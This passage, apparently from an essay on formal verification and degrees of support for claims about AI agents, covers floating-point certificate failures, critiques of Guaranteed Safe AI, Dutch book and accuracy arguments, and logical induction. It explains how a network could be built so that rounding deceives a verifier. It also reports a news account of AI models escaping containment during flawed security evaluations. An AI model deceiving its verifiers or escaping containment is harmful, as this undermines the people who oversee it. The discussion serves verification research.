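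Single precision, a common number format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only even ones. Suppose the file-clearer uses a small network to score how likely a file is to be needed, and deletes the file if the score is below 0.5. To produce the score, the network adds 16,777,216 to a number x and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic the score equals x, so a verifier can certify that the score is at least 0.9 whenever x is between 0.9 and 1. But the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216, so the score comes out as 0 and the agent deletes a file that the certificate seemed to protect.

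The order of operations matters as well. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 0 + x, which is the right answer. A certificate that passes a test on one chip can therefore fail on another that adds the same numbers in a different order.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but anyone who wants to deceive a verifier could build a network with a sum like this one. To prevent this, the verifier can prove a limit on the rounding error and require a margin at least that large. In the example the error can be as large as 1, so the verifier would have to show that the exact score is always at least 1.5. It can't show this, so it should refuse the certificate. The verifier also has to allow for rounding in its own calculations, for instance by rounding upper limits up and lower limits down.

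Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, goes further in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that conclusions about a network become completely irrelevant if the verifier treats its numbers as real numbers. This is too strong, because a conclusion with a large enough margin still holds after the computer rounds those numbers. It is harder to answer his point that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything current verification tools can usefully handle.

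### From the code to the world

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people shouldn't expect strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, at least in the near term. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the software's code wouldn't make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or even about what would happen if a transistor in the lander's computer was defective.

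About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If these figures apply and each failure has a single cause, perfect software would be a valuable improvement but would still leave a 40% chance of failure, down from 50%.

Dickson thinks the gap is much wider for the dangers that concern AI researchers most. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about a million times as much.

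Dickson points out that even a perfect proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of us is the one in the proof. Its wiring may differ from the design, or someone may have added a back door. A user can't inspect the machine behind an internet chatbot at all. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need continuous and intrusive physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

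Steve Omohundro, whose joint paper with Max Tegmark was one of Dickson's targets, joined the discussion that followed. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) wrote that he had seen a lot of misunderstanding in such discussions. His main reply to Dickson was that he and Tegmark were proposing something much more mundane. A DNA synthesiser can refuse to make any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that has approved it, so the machine doesn't need to predict what the sequence will do to a human body. The proof then only has to show that nobody can bypass the signature check.

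This makes the proof far more feasible, but the proof now guarantees that the machine makes only approved sequences. Whether those are harmless depends on the judgement of the people who approve them, which is as fallible as before. Omohundro also wants trustworthy records of where each component came from. Together with the tamper-detecting hardware he and Tegmark proposed, these records would help to show that a machine matches its proof, though both rest on assumptions about sensors and factories.

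Omohundro compares the method with bridge building. Engineers have equations, tables of material properties and rules for safe designs, and they know roughly where each applies. A proof checker could confirm that a new design follows all the rules, so nobody would have to take the designer's word for it. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful opponents, which is why he wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of attacker.

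One of Omohundro's examples is an attack called Rowhammer. Programmers assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it. An attacker can flip bits in nearby cells by reading certain cells repeatedly, and can use this to steal secret keys. This is almost exactly the kind of failure Fetzer had in mind, in which a program does what its code forbids because the hardware doesn't behave as described. Omohundro draws the opposite conclusion from Fetzer's. He wants a formal model of the electrical effect, and programs that provably avoid the access patterns that cause it. That would remove one false premise, but the new proof would depend on the electrical model being accurate.

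Hatfield-Dodds objects generally to proofs that use a world model, including those in Guaranteed Safe AI. He says they only move the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer researchers to spend the time directly studying what could go wrong and why.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both him and Dickson. It argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it covers everything that can really happen. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if no one knows the temperature or has complete data about the starting conditions. A monitor can watch for readings that contradict the model and, if it finds any, switch to a more cautious backup system.

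Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof adds no evidence about the world, but a proof can still be worthwhile if it replaces a question with one that is easier to check. Wrongful deletions may be so rare that an operator would have to watch the file-clearer for years to see one. If a proof reduces the question to whether the index is accurate, she can compare 10,000 entries with the programs they describe in an afternoon. A proof about the DNA sequence brings no such gain, because nobody knows how to check a model of the human body that is good enough for the proof.

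A cautious model can also be wrong. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" is a factual claim that needs evidence, and so is the claim that the model covers everything that can happen. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, its AI models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to contain them. No proof was involved, but a proof about a contained agent would have relied on the same false premise that the agent was isolated.

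### Failed proofs or unsupported premises

Of these cases, only the Lean bug involved a checker accepting a proof that didn't establish its conclusion. In the others, a premise was false, or the proved statement was narrower than what people wanted. Testing could not have found a valid proof with true premises and a false conclusion.

If people blame the premises for every failure, "proof never fails" becomes true by definition, and the operator of a damaged computer has no reason to care. She needs to know whether she can rely on the agent more with the proof than without it, and the evidence suggests that she often can. In 105 million hostile runs of lean-zip, the verified code showed no memory faults. The two faults that did appear were in parts that a careful reader of the theorem would have known to distrust, and it is useful to know where doubt remains even when nobody can say how much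 there is.

The proof could still do harm if it leads her to remove backups or stop testing the parts it doesn't cover. It could also take more effort than it is worth where the premises are hopeless, as with the harmless DNA sequence. These are good reasons to support the premises before relying on a proof, and sometimes to work on something else instead, but they don't show that deduction itself is unreliable.

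The cases support the order of the engineer's figures fairly well, but not their size. Mistakes in specifications and at interfaces seem to cause trouble more often than checkers that accept bad proofs. Nobody has counted the verified programs, so we can't use the cases to quantify either doubt.

Omohundro observed that any belief can be added to a proof as an axiom, and that cryptographers already do this with the unproved assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If that assumption is false, the guarantees that depend on it may fail. He wanted a precise and justified measure of how likely such assumptions, including the laws of physics, are to be true, but he didn't think the philosophical foundations for one existed yet.

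## Whether degrees of support must be probabilities

The engineer treated her doubts about the file-clearing agent as probabilities when she added them up. Adams's bound depends on this because it uses the addition rule. Arguments from betting and from accuracy aim to show that a rational person's credences must follow the rules of probability. Several theories of support drop some of those rules, which would change what she can conclude from her figures.

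### Two bets and a certain loss

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that the index is accurate and 0.6 that it isn't. If its credences set the prices it thinks fair, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the index is accurate, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it isn't. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent spends $1.20, gets $1 back, and loses 20 cents whether or not the index is accurate. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two bets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

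A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in "Truth and Probability", and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices follow the rules. The Dutch book argument needs both results, because following the rules would offer no protection if people who followed them were just as open to a guaranteed loss.

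The agent can't always refuse to bet, because the file-clearer in effect bets on the index each time it deletes a file. But nobody makes it accept a package of bets that a clever opponent has put together. Alan Hájek points out that the same credences also allow a sure gain. If the bookmaker buys both bets from the agent at 60 cents each, the agent makes 20 cents. Hájek repairs the argument by having agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both bets at 60 cents each, so the incoherent agent has no advantage to offset its losses.

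Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that losing money has no bearing on whether a belief is true. Brian Skyrms takes the loss as a dramatic illustration of an inconsistency in the agent, which values the pair of bets at $1.20 even though the pair is just a dollar under another description. This is a better reading of the argument, but it places the fault in how the agent values the bets, and the original question was what the agent should believe.

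The rules of probability require certainty about every logical truth, so a bookmaker who knows more mathematics can also profit from an agent that sensibly gives an unproved theorem a credence of 0.9. A market-based criterion for logical statements is meant to avoid this problem.

### Closer to the truth in every case

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) argues from accuracy instead of money. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the statement is true, or to 0 if the statement is false. Joyce argues that for any credences that break the rules of probability, some alternative set that follows them is more accurate in every possible case.

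Squared error is one way to measure this. If the index is accurate, the ideal credences are 1 and 0, and the error of the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If the index is inaccurate, the error is again 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the error would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The agent can therefore know, without looking at the index, that those credences would have been closer to the truth.

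A graph shows why this always works for a statement and its negation. The horizontal axis is the credence in the statement, and the vertical axis is the credence in its negation. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. A perpendicular from any point off the line meets it at a point that is closer to both ends, by Pythagoras's theorem. In Joyce's example, the starting point is (0.6, 0.2) and the perpendicular meets the line at (0.7, 0.3). If a point is already on the line, no other point is closer to both ends, so this criticism doesn't apply to coherent credences.

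The result depends on how we measure error. If we use plain distance, without squaring, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either case, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also have an error of 1. The errors of any pair of credences add up to 2 across the two cases, so no pair can have a lower error than another in both.

Defenders of the argument reply that plain distance rewards exaggeration. If an agent has a credence of 0.7 in a statement, the error it should expect from reporting x is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which is smallest when x is 1. The agent would therefore expect to do best by claiming certainty. With squared error, it expects to do best by reporting 0.7. A score is "strictly proper" if an agent with any coherent credences expects to do better by reporting them than by reporting any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility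 Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) presents a version of Joyce's result that covers every continuous score of this kind.

A critic can object that this requirement protects coherent credences but not others. The philosopher John Norton, who argues in *Why Not Bayes* that no rules of inductive inference apply everywhere, regards such arguments as circular. The charge has some force against anyone who presents the result as a proof from neutral premises. But a person can reject a score that rewards exaggeration without first accepting the addition rule.

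Both arguments are about credences. They extend to degrees of support only if people's credences ought to match the support their evidence gives, and Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have found a case where this requirement conflicts with Joyce's argument. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. On the squared-error score, every alternative that is sure to be more accurate changes the 0.7, which matches the evidence. This is a problem for Joyce's argument but hardly for its conclusion. A 0.7 chance of heads means a 0.3 chance of tails, so the person should correct the 0.6, even though credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would be less accurate than the original pair if the coin landed tails.

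The argument also assumes that a credence doesn't affect what it is about. If an operator reads the agent's credences and repairs the index whenever the agent seems doubtful, adopting credences that the argument counts as more accurate could change the operator's behavior and make those credences inaccurate. Joyce has since accepted that the argument doesn't apply to such cases, which may be common for agents whose operators monitor them.

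### Firmness and increase in firmness

When the engineer says that a test log supports her claim, she might mean that the claim is probable given the log, or that the log makes the claim more probable. In the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Rudolf Carnap called the first concept firmness and the second increase in firmness. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the firmness is P(H | E), and the simplest measure of the increase is P(H | E) − P(H).

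How probable a claim is can differ greatly from how much a piece of evidence raises its probability. The claim that the guard is perfect was very probable after the 5,000 clean runs, but the runs had raised its probability only from 90% to 90.04%. Suppose instead that one disk in a thousand has junctions, and a scan raises the probability for tonight's disk from 0.1% to 10%. The scan is strong evidence of junctions, even though the disk probably has none.

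Firmness, the probability of a claim given the evidence, follows the rules of probability, but the increase in firmness that evidence produces does not. When evidence raises the probability of a claim by 0.0004, it lowers the probability of the negation by the same amount, so the two changes add up to 0, whereas the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know the firmness, while the increase measures how useful a particular test was.

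### How much evidence lies behind a number

Firmness leaves out what John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the "weight" of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points. If a coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.5. Many people would also say 0.5 for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, though they would have almost no evidence for it.

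Someone who uses single probabilities can represent this difference by how much new evidence changes each probability. Suppose she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1) / (n + 2). Ten heads in a row would raise her probability for the unknown coin from 0.5 to 11/12, or about 0.92, but for the tested coin only to 511/1,012, or about 0.505.

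This answers the objection that probability theory can't distinguish the coins. But the figure 0.5 alone doesn't distinguish them, so an engineer who reports only that figure leaves out information her reader needs. Treating every bias as equally likely is also an assumption that ignorance doesn't justify.

### Intervals and uncommitted belief

Imprecise probability theory replaces the single probability function with a set of them and reports the lowest and highest values. The tested coin might get 0.47 to 0.53 and the unknown coin 0.1 to 0.9, with the wider interval reflecting weaker evidence. An agent with these intervals can avoid Dutch books by buying a $1 bet on the unknown coin only below 10 cents and selling one only above 90 cents.

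Adam Elga objects that such an agent can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers it a bet that loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, then a second that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees $5. An agent whose credence in heads is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 may refuse each bet, because each has a negative expected value under some of the probabilities in its set. An agent with a single credence in heads would accept the first bet if that credence is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, so it would always accept at least one. Defenders can reply that an agent that knows both offers are coming should judge them as a package.

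Miriam Schoenfield has shown that, if the score used to measure accuracy meets certain conditions, every imprecise state of belief has a precise alternative that is exactly as accurate in every case. If she is right about those conditions, accuracy alone can never require an interval. Jason Konek replies that no single score suits every situation, since a score for intervals also reflects an attitude to risk.

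Dempster-Shafer theory lets some belief remain uncommitted. Suppose a scanner has a 0.9 probability of working and reports that a disk has no junctions. If the scanner works, the report is true, and if it is broken, the report is no evidence either way. The theory assigns 0.9 to "no junctions" and 0 to "junctions", and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The belief in a statement is the total assigned to possibilities that imply it, so the beliefs in a statement and its negation can add up to less than 1.

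Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their assignments, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. If a second scanner, with a 0.8 probability of working, gives the same report, the uncommitted part falls to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the belief in "no junctions" rises to 0.98. This is a natural way to handle sources that might be worthless, and it doesn't require inventing a prior probability for junctions.

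A probabilist will say that this probability matters too much to leave out. Suppose 99% of disks have junctions, and the scanner is broken in 10% of scans and then always reports none. In 1,000 scans, about 10 disks have no junctions and get a correct report, while about 99 have junctions and get the same report from a broken scanner. After one such report, the probability of no junctions is therefore only 10/109, or about 9%. Dempster's rule gives the same answer if one adds the 99% as a further source. Someone who doesn't know the 99% figure may mistakenly treat the 0.9 as safe to rely on.

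### Support that doesn't accumulate doubt

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory grades disbelief with whole numbers. A possibility has rank 0 if the agent doesn't disbelieve it at all, and a higher rank the more far-fetched the agent finds it. A statement's rank is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. The agent believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0.

The theory is good at describing plain beliefs that a person can later give up. If the engineer believes that the index is accurate and that the specification is right, she also believes both together, because the possibility that at least one is wrong is as far-fetched as the less far-fetched of the two errors. If she discovers an error in the index, she can drop that belief and fall back on the next most plausible possibilities, whereas a statement with probability 1 would have to stay at 1.

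One can think of a rank as an order of magnitude. With a base of 0.001, rank 1 stands for a probability of around 0.001 and rank 2 for around 0.000001. Taking the lowest rank works well for a few doubts, because the sum of three probabilities near 0.001 is still near 0.001. It fails for the 5,000 index entries, because ranking theory lets the engineer believe that all of them are accurate even if the chance of that is only 0.7%.

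L. J. Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) measures support for a claim by which possible causes of failure the evidence has ruled out. Investigators list the circumstances that could make the claim fail, in order of importance, and the claim rises one grade each time it survives a test that adds the next circumstance. The file-clearer might be tested on ordinary disks, then with capital letters in file names, then with junctions, then with programs that start during a run. If it passes the first three tests, the claim that it is reliable has grade 3 out of 4, and a million more nights on ordinary disks won't raise the grade.

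In Cohen's best-known example, only 499 of the 1,000 people watching a rodeo paid, so the probability that any given spectator got in without paying is 0.501. Few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against a spectator on that basis. Cohen's explanation is that nothing in the evidence eliminates the possibility that this spectator paid.

The probabilist can account for much of this. The theory that the agent fails on junctions predicts clean nights on ordinary disks, so those nights barely affect it, but one clean night on a disk with junctions could refute it. A court can demand weightier evidence as well as a high probability. Cohen's grades don't show how often the remaining danger arises, so a grade of 3 out of 4 would be little comfort if programs started during a run every night.

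In *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024) use no degrees of support. Their logic, SBTrust, describes decision trust, the willingness to depend on something although it could turn out badly. One statement supports another if the second is true in all the most likely situations where the first is true. An agent trusts a conclusion based on some ground if it believes the ground and believes that the ground supports the conclusion.

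Support in this sense is "non-monotonic", meaning new information can cancel it. In their example, a defective delivery supports both the claim that an online seller is unreliable and the claim that the seller will give a refund. When the refund arrives, the customer no longer has to conclude that the seller is unreliable.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what "most likely" means. Suppose that, given a defective delivery, the probability of an unreliable seller and the probability of a refund are both 0.9. Then the probability that the seller is reliable, given the refund as well, is at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%, so a refund the customer already expected can't improve her opinion of the seller much. If both probabilities are only 0.6, the limit is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%, and the refund could reverse her opinion. Probability theory can therefore represent the example and show how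 strong the first piece of support must be to keep the refund from reversing her opinion.

SBTrust also holds that whatever supports each of two statements supports both together. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 files is needed and nobody knows which. If the evidence supported "this file isn't needed" for every file, it would support the claim that none is needed, which contradicts the fact that one is. SBTrust rules this out because nothing possible can support a contradiction, and this is a sensible warning to an agent about to delete all 1,000. An agent that uses probabilities gets the same warning, because deleting them all is certain to do harm, and it can still say that each file is 99.9% likely to be safe to delete.

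### What changes for a claim about an agent

The engineer can still use Adams's bound with intervals. Suppose she replaces her figures with doubts of 0.005 to 0.02 about the index, 0.01 to 0.05 about the specification and at most 0.001 about the checker. The highest values add up to 0.071, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.929 under every probability function in her set. The same calculation works for Dempster-Shafer beliefs.

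With ranks, Cohen's grades and support in SBTrust, a conjunction can be as well supported as its weakest part. If a clean run is well supported for each of 365 nights, a clean year can therefore be equally well supported, even if its probability is only 69%. This seems a good reason to use probabilities or intervals for claims about many runs, many components or many changes to an agent. A list of the dangers the tests have eliminated is still useful alongside the probability or interval.

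Comparison is harder under theories with weaker requirements. Any two single probabilities can be compared, but if one agent's probability of a clean night is between 0.90 and 0.99 and another's is between 0.95 and 0.96, neither is plainly more reliable. Cohen's grades allow comparison only between claims that have been put through the same list of tests, and SBTrust has no grades to compare. Even the accuracy argument is weaker when an agent only orders statements by confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way of scoring such orderings leads to requirements that guarantee only that a Dempster-Shafer belief function can represent complete and consistent orderings. Eric Raidl and Spohn use a slightly different scoring method to argue for ranking theory.

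An operator who sets a threshold must also choose which number has to reach it. If she requires 0.95 for "no junctions", the single scanner's report fails when she uses belief, which is 0.9, but passes when she uses the degree to which the evidence leaves the claim open, which is 1. With intervals, the cautious rule is to require the lowest value to reach the threshold. How high the threshold should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and SBTrust provides no way to require more support for deleting a database than for deleting a temporary file.

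## Degrees of support for statements not yet proved

Suppose the engineer hasn't finished her proof that the file-clearing agent never deletes a marked file. She has the whole program, so if the claim is provable, it already follows from what she knows. She may feel 90% confident in it, but ordinary probability theory requires her credence to be 1 if the claim follows from what she knows and 0 if its negation does.

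*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that a reasoner that always obeys the rules of probability must know every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. This follows from the rule that if A implies B, then P(A) can't exceed P(B), because B is true whenever A is. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "The 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7." If B is true, it follows from arithmetic, so A implies B, and anyone certain of A must also be certain of B.

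A person can have the complete plan of Soares and Fallenstein's chain-reaction machine and still not know where the ball will come out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows its program may be unsure of the output because a coin toss they didn't see determined the input, and they can't work out how the coin landed just by thinking. They may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and they haven't worked it out. They can settle that question by thinking, without observing anything new. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

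The need for degrees of support comes up in ordinary programming. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes an agent choosing between two methods of sorting a set of data. The agent could run both to find out which is faster, but then it would have nothing left to decide. It knows that one method is usually faster, but probability theory doesn't explain how to apply that knowledge to a question whose answer is already fixed. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much either. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that a program that searches for proofs up to a certain length either finds one or doesn't, and an agent dealing with unfamiliar code may need a graded answer before the search ends.

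Mathematicians often assign probabilities to statements they have not yet proved. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, mentions that a large number N has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, given what is known before anyone tries to divide it. For a number with about 100 digits, that is roughly 1 in 230. Someone who then notices that the number is odd should double the probability to 1 in 115, although the number was always either prime or not.

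### Relaxing the rules

Ian Hacking proposed in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that a person's credences need to respect only the implications she knows about. Until the engineer discovers that A implies B, she may be more confident of A than of B. Hacking also observed that someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because she has never put the two together. His account describes real people much better than the assumption of omniscience does. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it specifies only when the engineer has to correct her credences, not what they should be before she finds the implication.

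To explain how old evidence can support a new theory, Daniel Garber (1983) treated "A implies B" as a statement that a person can be unsure of and later learn. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. Because they were already certain of the oddity, it couldn't raise the theory's probability by the usual rule. On Garber's account, learning that the theory implies the oddity raised it. The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's article. Suppose you are 50% sure of a formula for the surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. You then learn that if you set the height to 0, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula is certain to pass this test, and you think there was a 10% chance that yours was wrong and would pass anyway. Your credence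 should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Garber's reasoner still has to get every combination of "and", "or" and "not" right, which is too much to ask, since even 300 unrelated statements have about 10^90 combinations of true and false.

In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what it takes for probabilities to be consistent across a whole formal language, a standard that gives every theorem probability 1. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, he required consistency only within a limited set of statements, and only with respect to deductions the reasoner can make inside that set. If the engineer is considering 40 statements about the code that reads the index, her credences in them have to fit the deductions available among those 40. When she adds a lemma that connects two of them, she may have to change her credences. This weaker requirement is manageable and resembles how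 people work on a problem, but her credence in a claim can then depend on which other statements she happens to be considering.

All three proposals permit 90% confidence in an unproved claim, but they are much less help in deciding whether 90% is better than 40%.

### A market in unproved statements

In logical induction, credences are judged by how well they would hold up against people betting on them over a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues, most of whom worked at MIRI, had already found one method for learning logical relationships, such as that two statements can't both be true, and another for learning how often statements of a certain kind are true. MIRI reported that these methods seemed hard to combine, but logical induction learns both the relationships and the frequencies.

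It starts with a deductive process, which publishes theorems day by day, much as a community of mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a public database. By day n, the process might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The reasoner acts as a market in which each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a statement is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share, so a credence of 0.75 is a price of 75 cents.

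A trader is a strategy for deciding each day what to buy and sell, based on the prices so far. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For example, if a statement and its double negation have different prices, an efficient trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

A trader's performance is judged by valuing its shares in every way that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these valuations show unlimited possible gains but never a loss greater than some fixed amount, such as $10. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day 20, the trader has spent less than $10 by then, and it gains 50 cents a day from that day on.

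The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market by winning without limit while risking a limited amount. This is weaker than the ban on Dutch books, because a bookmaker who knows more theorems than the reasoner may still win some money.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any deductive process. In the simplest case, a single trader bets on a single statement, buying when the price is below 60 cents, selling when it is above, and trading less and less as the price gets closer to 60. The algorithm sets the price at 60 cents, so the trader neither buys nor sells.

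With many statements, the price of one may affect what the trader does with the others. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A theorem of Brouwer's then guarantees prices at which the trader has no reason to trade, as Oscar Cunningham explains in another comment on Yuan's article. Without this requirement, some statements would have no stable price, such as "This statement's price is below 50 cents." Below 50 cents the statement is true and worth buying, and at 50 cents or more it is false and worth selling.

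The algorithm handles all efficient traders by working through a list of them, adding more each day, and merging their orders into those of one giant trader. It limits how much each trader on the list can lose, so that one's losses can't cancel out another's endless gains. If any of them could exploit the market, the giant trader could too. But the algorithm chooses prices that leave the giant trader nothing to gain, so none of them can.

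### A distant digit of pi

Suppose that each day the market has to price a new statement of the form "The digit of pi at this position is a 7", and the positions increase so fast that nobody has time to compute the digits before trading. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. If the market keeps charging 15 cents, a trader can sell one share in each statement and collect $150 after 1,000 sales. If about a tenth of the statements turn out to be true, the trader eventually pays out about $100 and keeps about $50. If the market charges only 5 cents, the trader can make the same profit by buying. The trader must stake only a small part of its money at a time, so that an unlucky run can't take it below its floor. The market can avoid endless losses only by bringing the price of such statements close to 10 cents.

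Yuan notes that nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. The market can set its prices without such a proof, using the frequency of each digit among those the deductive process has already worked out. When the process reaches a distant digit, the price of the statement that it is a 7 moves to nearly $1 or nearly nothing. If there were an efficient way to tell which distant digits are 7s, a trader could use it, so 10 cents would no longer be a safe price.

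The file-clearer could estimate in the same way how likely it is that another program will need a certain file tonight. If the answer to such questions has been yes 2% of the time, and no efficient method can pick out the questions whose answer is yes, then 2% is the right credence for now.

### What the criterion guarantees

Many good properties follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could exploit a market that lacked them. One is convergence, where the price of each statement approaches a limit. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time.

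The final prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for everything that can be disproved. This is a weak guarantee by itself, because a reasoner that gives every statement probability 0 until someone proves it will also end up with 1 for every theorem.

More impressively, a logical inductor can learn to trust statements long before it could check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and running it on input n takes 2^n days. For input 30 that is almost three million years. Each statement "On input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" has a proof, because running the program would confirm it. For all large enough n, a logical inductor prices the nth statement close to $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust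 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

For the engineer, the corresponding statements would be "On disk n, the code deletes no marked file," with one statement for each disk in an endless list of descriptions. If each statement has a proof, a logical inductor would learn to assign a high probability to the next disk being safe, even if she never found a general proof. This is the kind of reasoning people use when they trust a log of clean nights, applied to facts that follow from the code.

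The inductor is calibrated in the long run if the share of true statements settles down: if it prices infinitely many statements at about 80 cents, and the share of them that are true settles, it settles at about 80%. But the share may never settle. Suppose statements come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines whether all the statements in a batch are true or all are false. Although 50 cents is the right price for each statement, nearly all the statements so far will have been true after a large true batch, and the inductor will look badly calibrated until a larger false batch arrives.

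A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices more than its current ones, which is much harder to achieve in formal systems that rely on proof alone.

### No promise about tonight

Under these guarantees, prices will be good from some day on, but there is no useful limit on when that day comes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. A logical inductor would still be one if its first billion days of prices were replaced with nonsense. If the engineer's inductor assigns her claim a probability of 97% tonight, the criterion alone gives her no reason to trust that figure.

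One of the reviewers of MIRI's work raised the same problem about long-run guarantees in general. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm may do well long before the theorems require it to, as many statistical methods do, but someone would have to run it to show this, and that isn't feasible. They describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has to simulate a growing list of traders and search for prices that satisfy all of them at once.

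The algorithm also has no way to look for evidence that bears on the one claim the engineer wants to know about. Corfield thinks this leaves out the most interesting part of mathematical belief. He quotes the mathematician John Morgan, who recalled that experts had no agreed view on whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded most of them, though none of it was directly about Poincaré's. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that if an efficient procedure could turn such insights into predictions, some trader would use it, and the algorithm would eventually have to match that trader's predictions. That seems correct, but the engineer still wouldn't know where to look for evidence.

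Gaifman suggested that a reasoner's confidence in a claim about every number should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more examples and finds no exception. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a result that no computable method can do this while also avoiding unjustified certainty and being even weakly consistent. A logical inductor will therefore never become certain of some true generalisations that have no proof, however many cases it sees.

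Logical induction gives a precise criterion for degrees of support for unproved mathematics, and the criterion implies much of what people had wanted from such degrees. Someone who accepts only proof can therefore no longer object that these degrees make no sense, or that any number is as good as another. The remaining objection is practical, and it is serious for anyone who has to act soon.

### Short proofs about a trained network

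When a claim takes too much computation to prove exactly, a more practical approach is to prove a weaker one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much weaker it has to be. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

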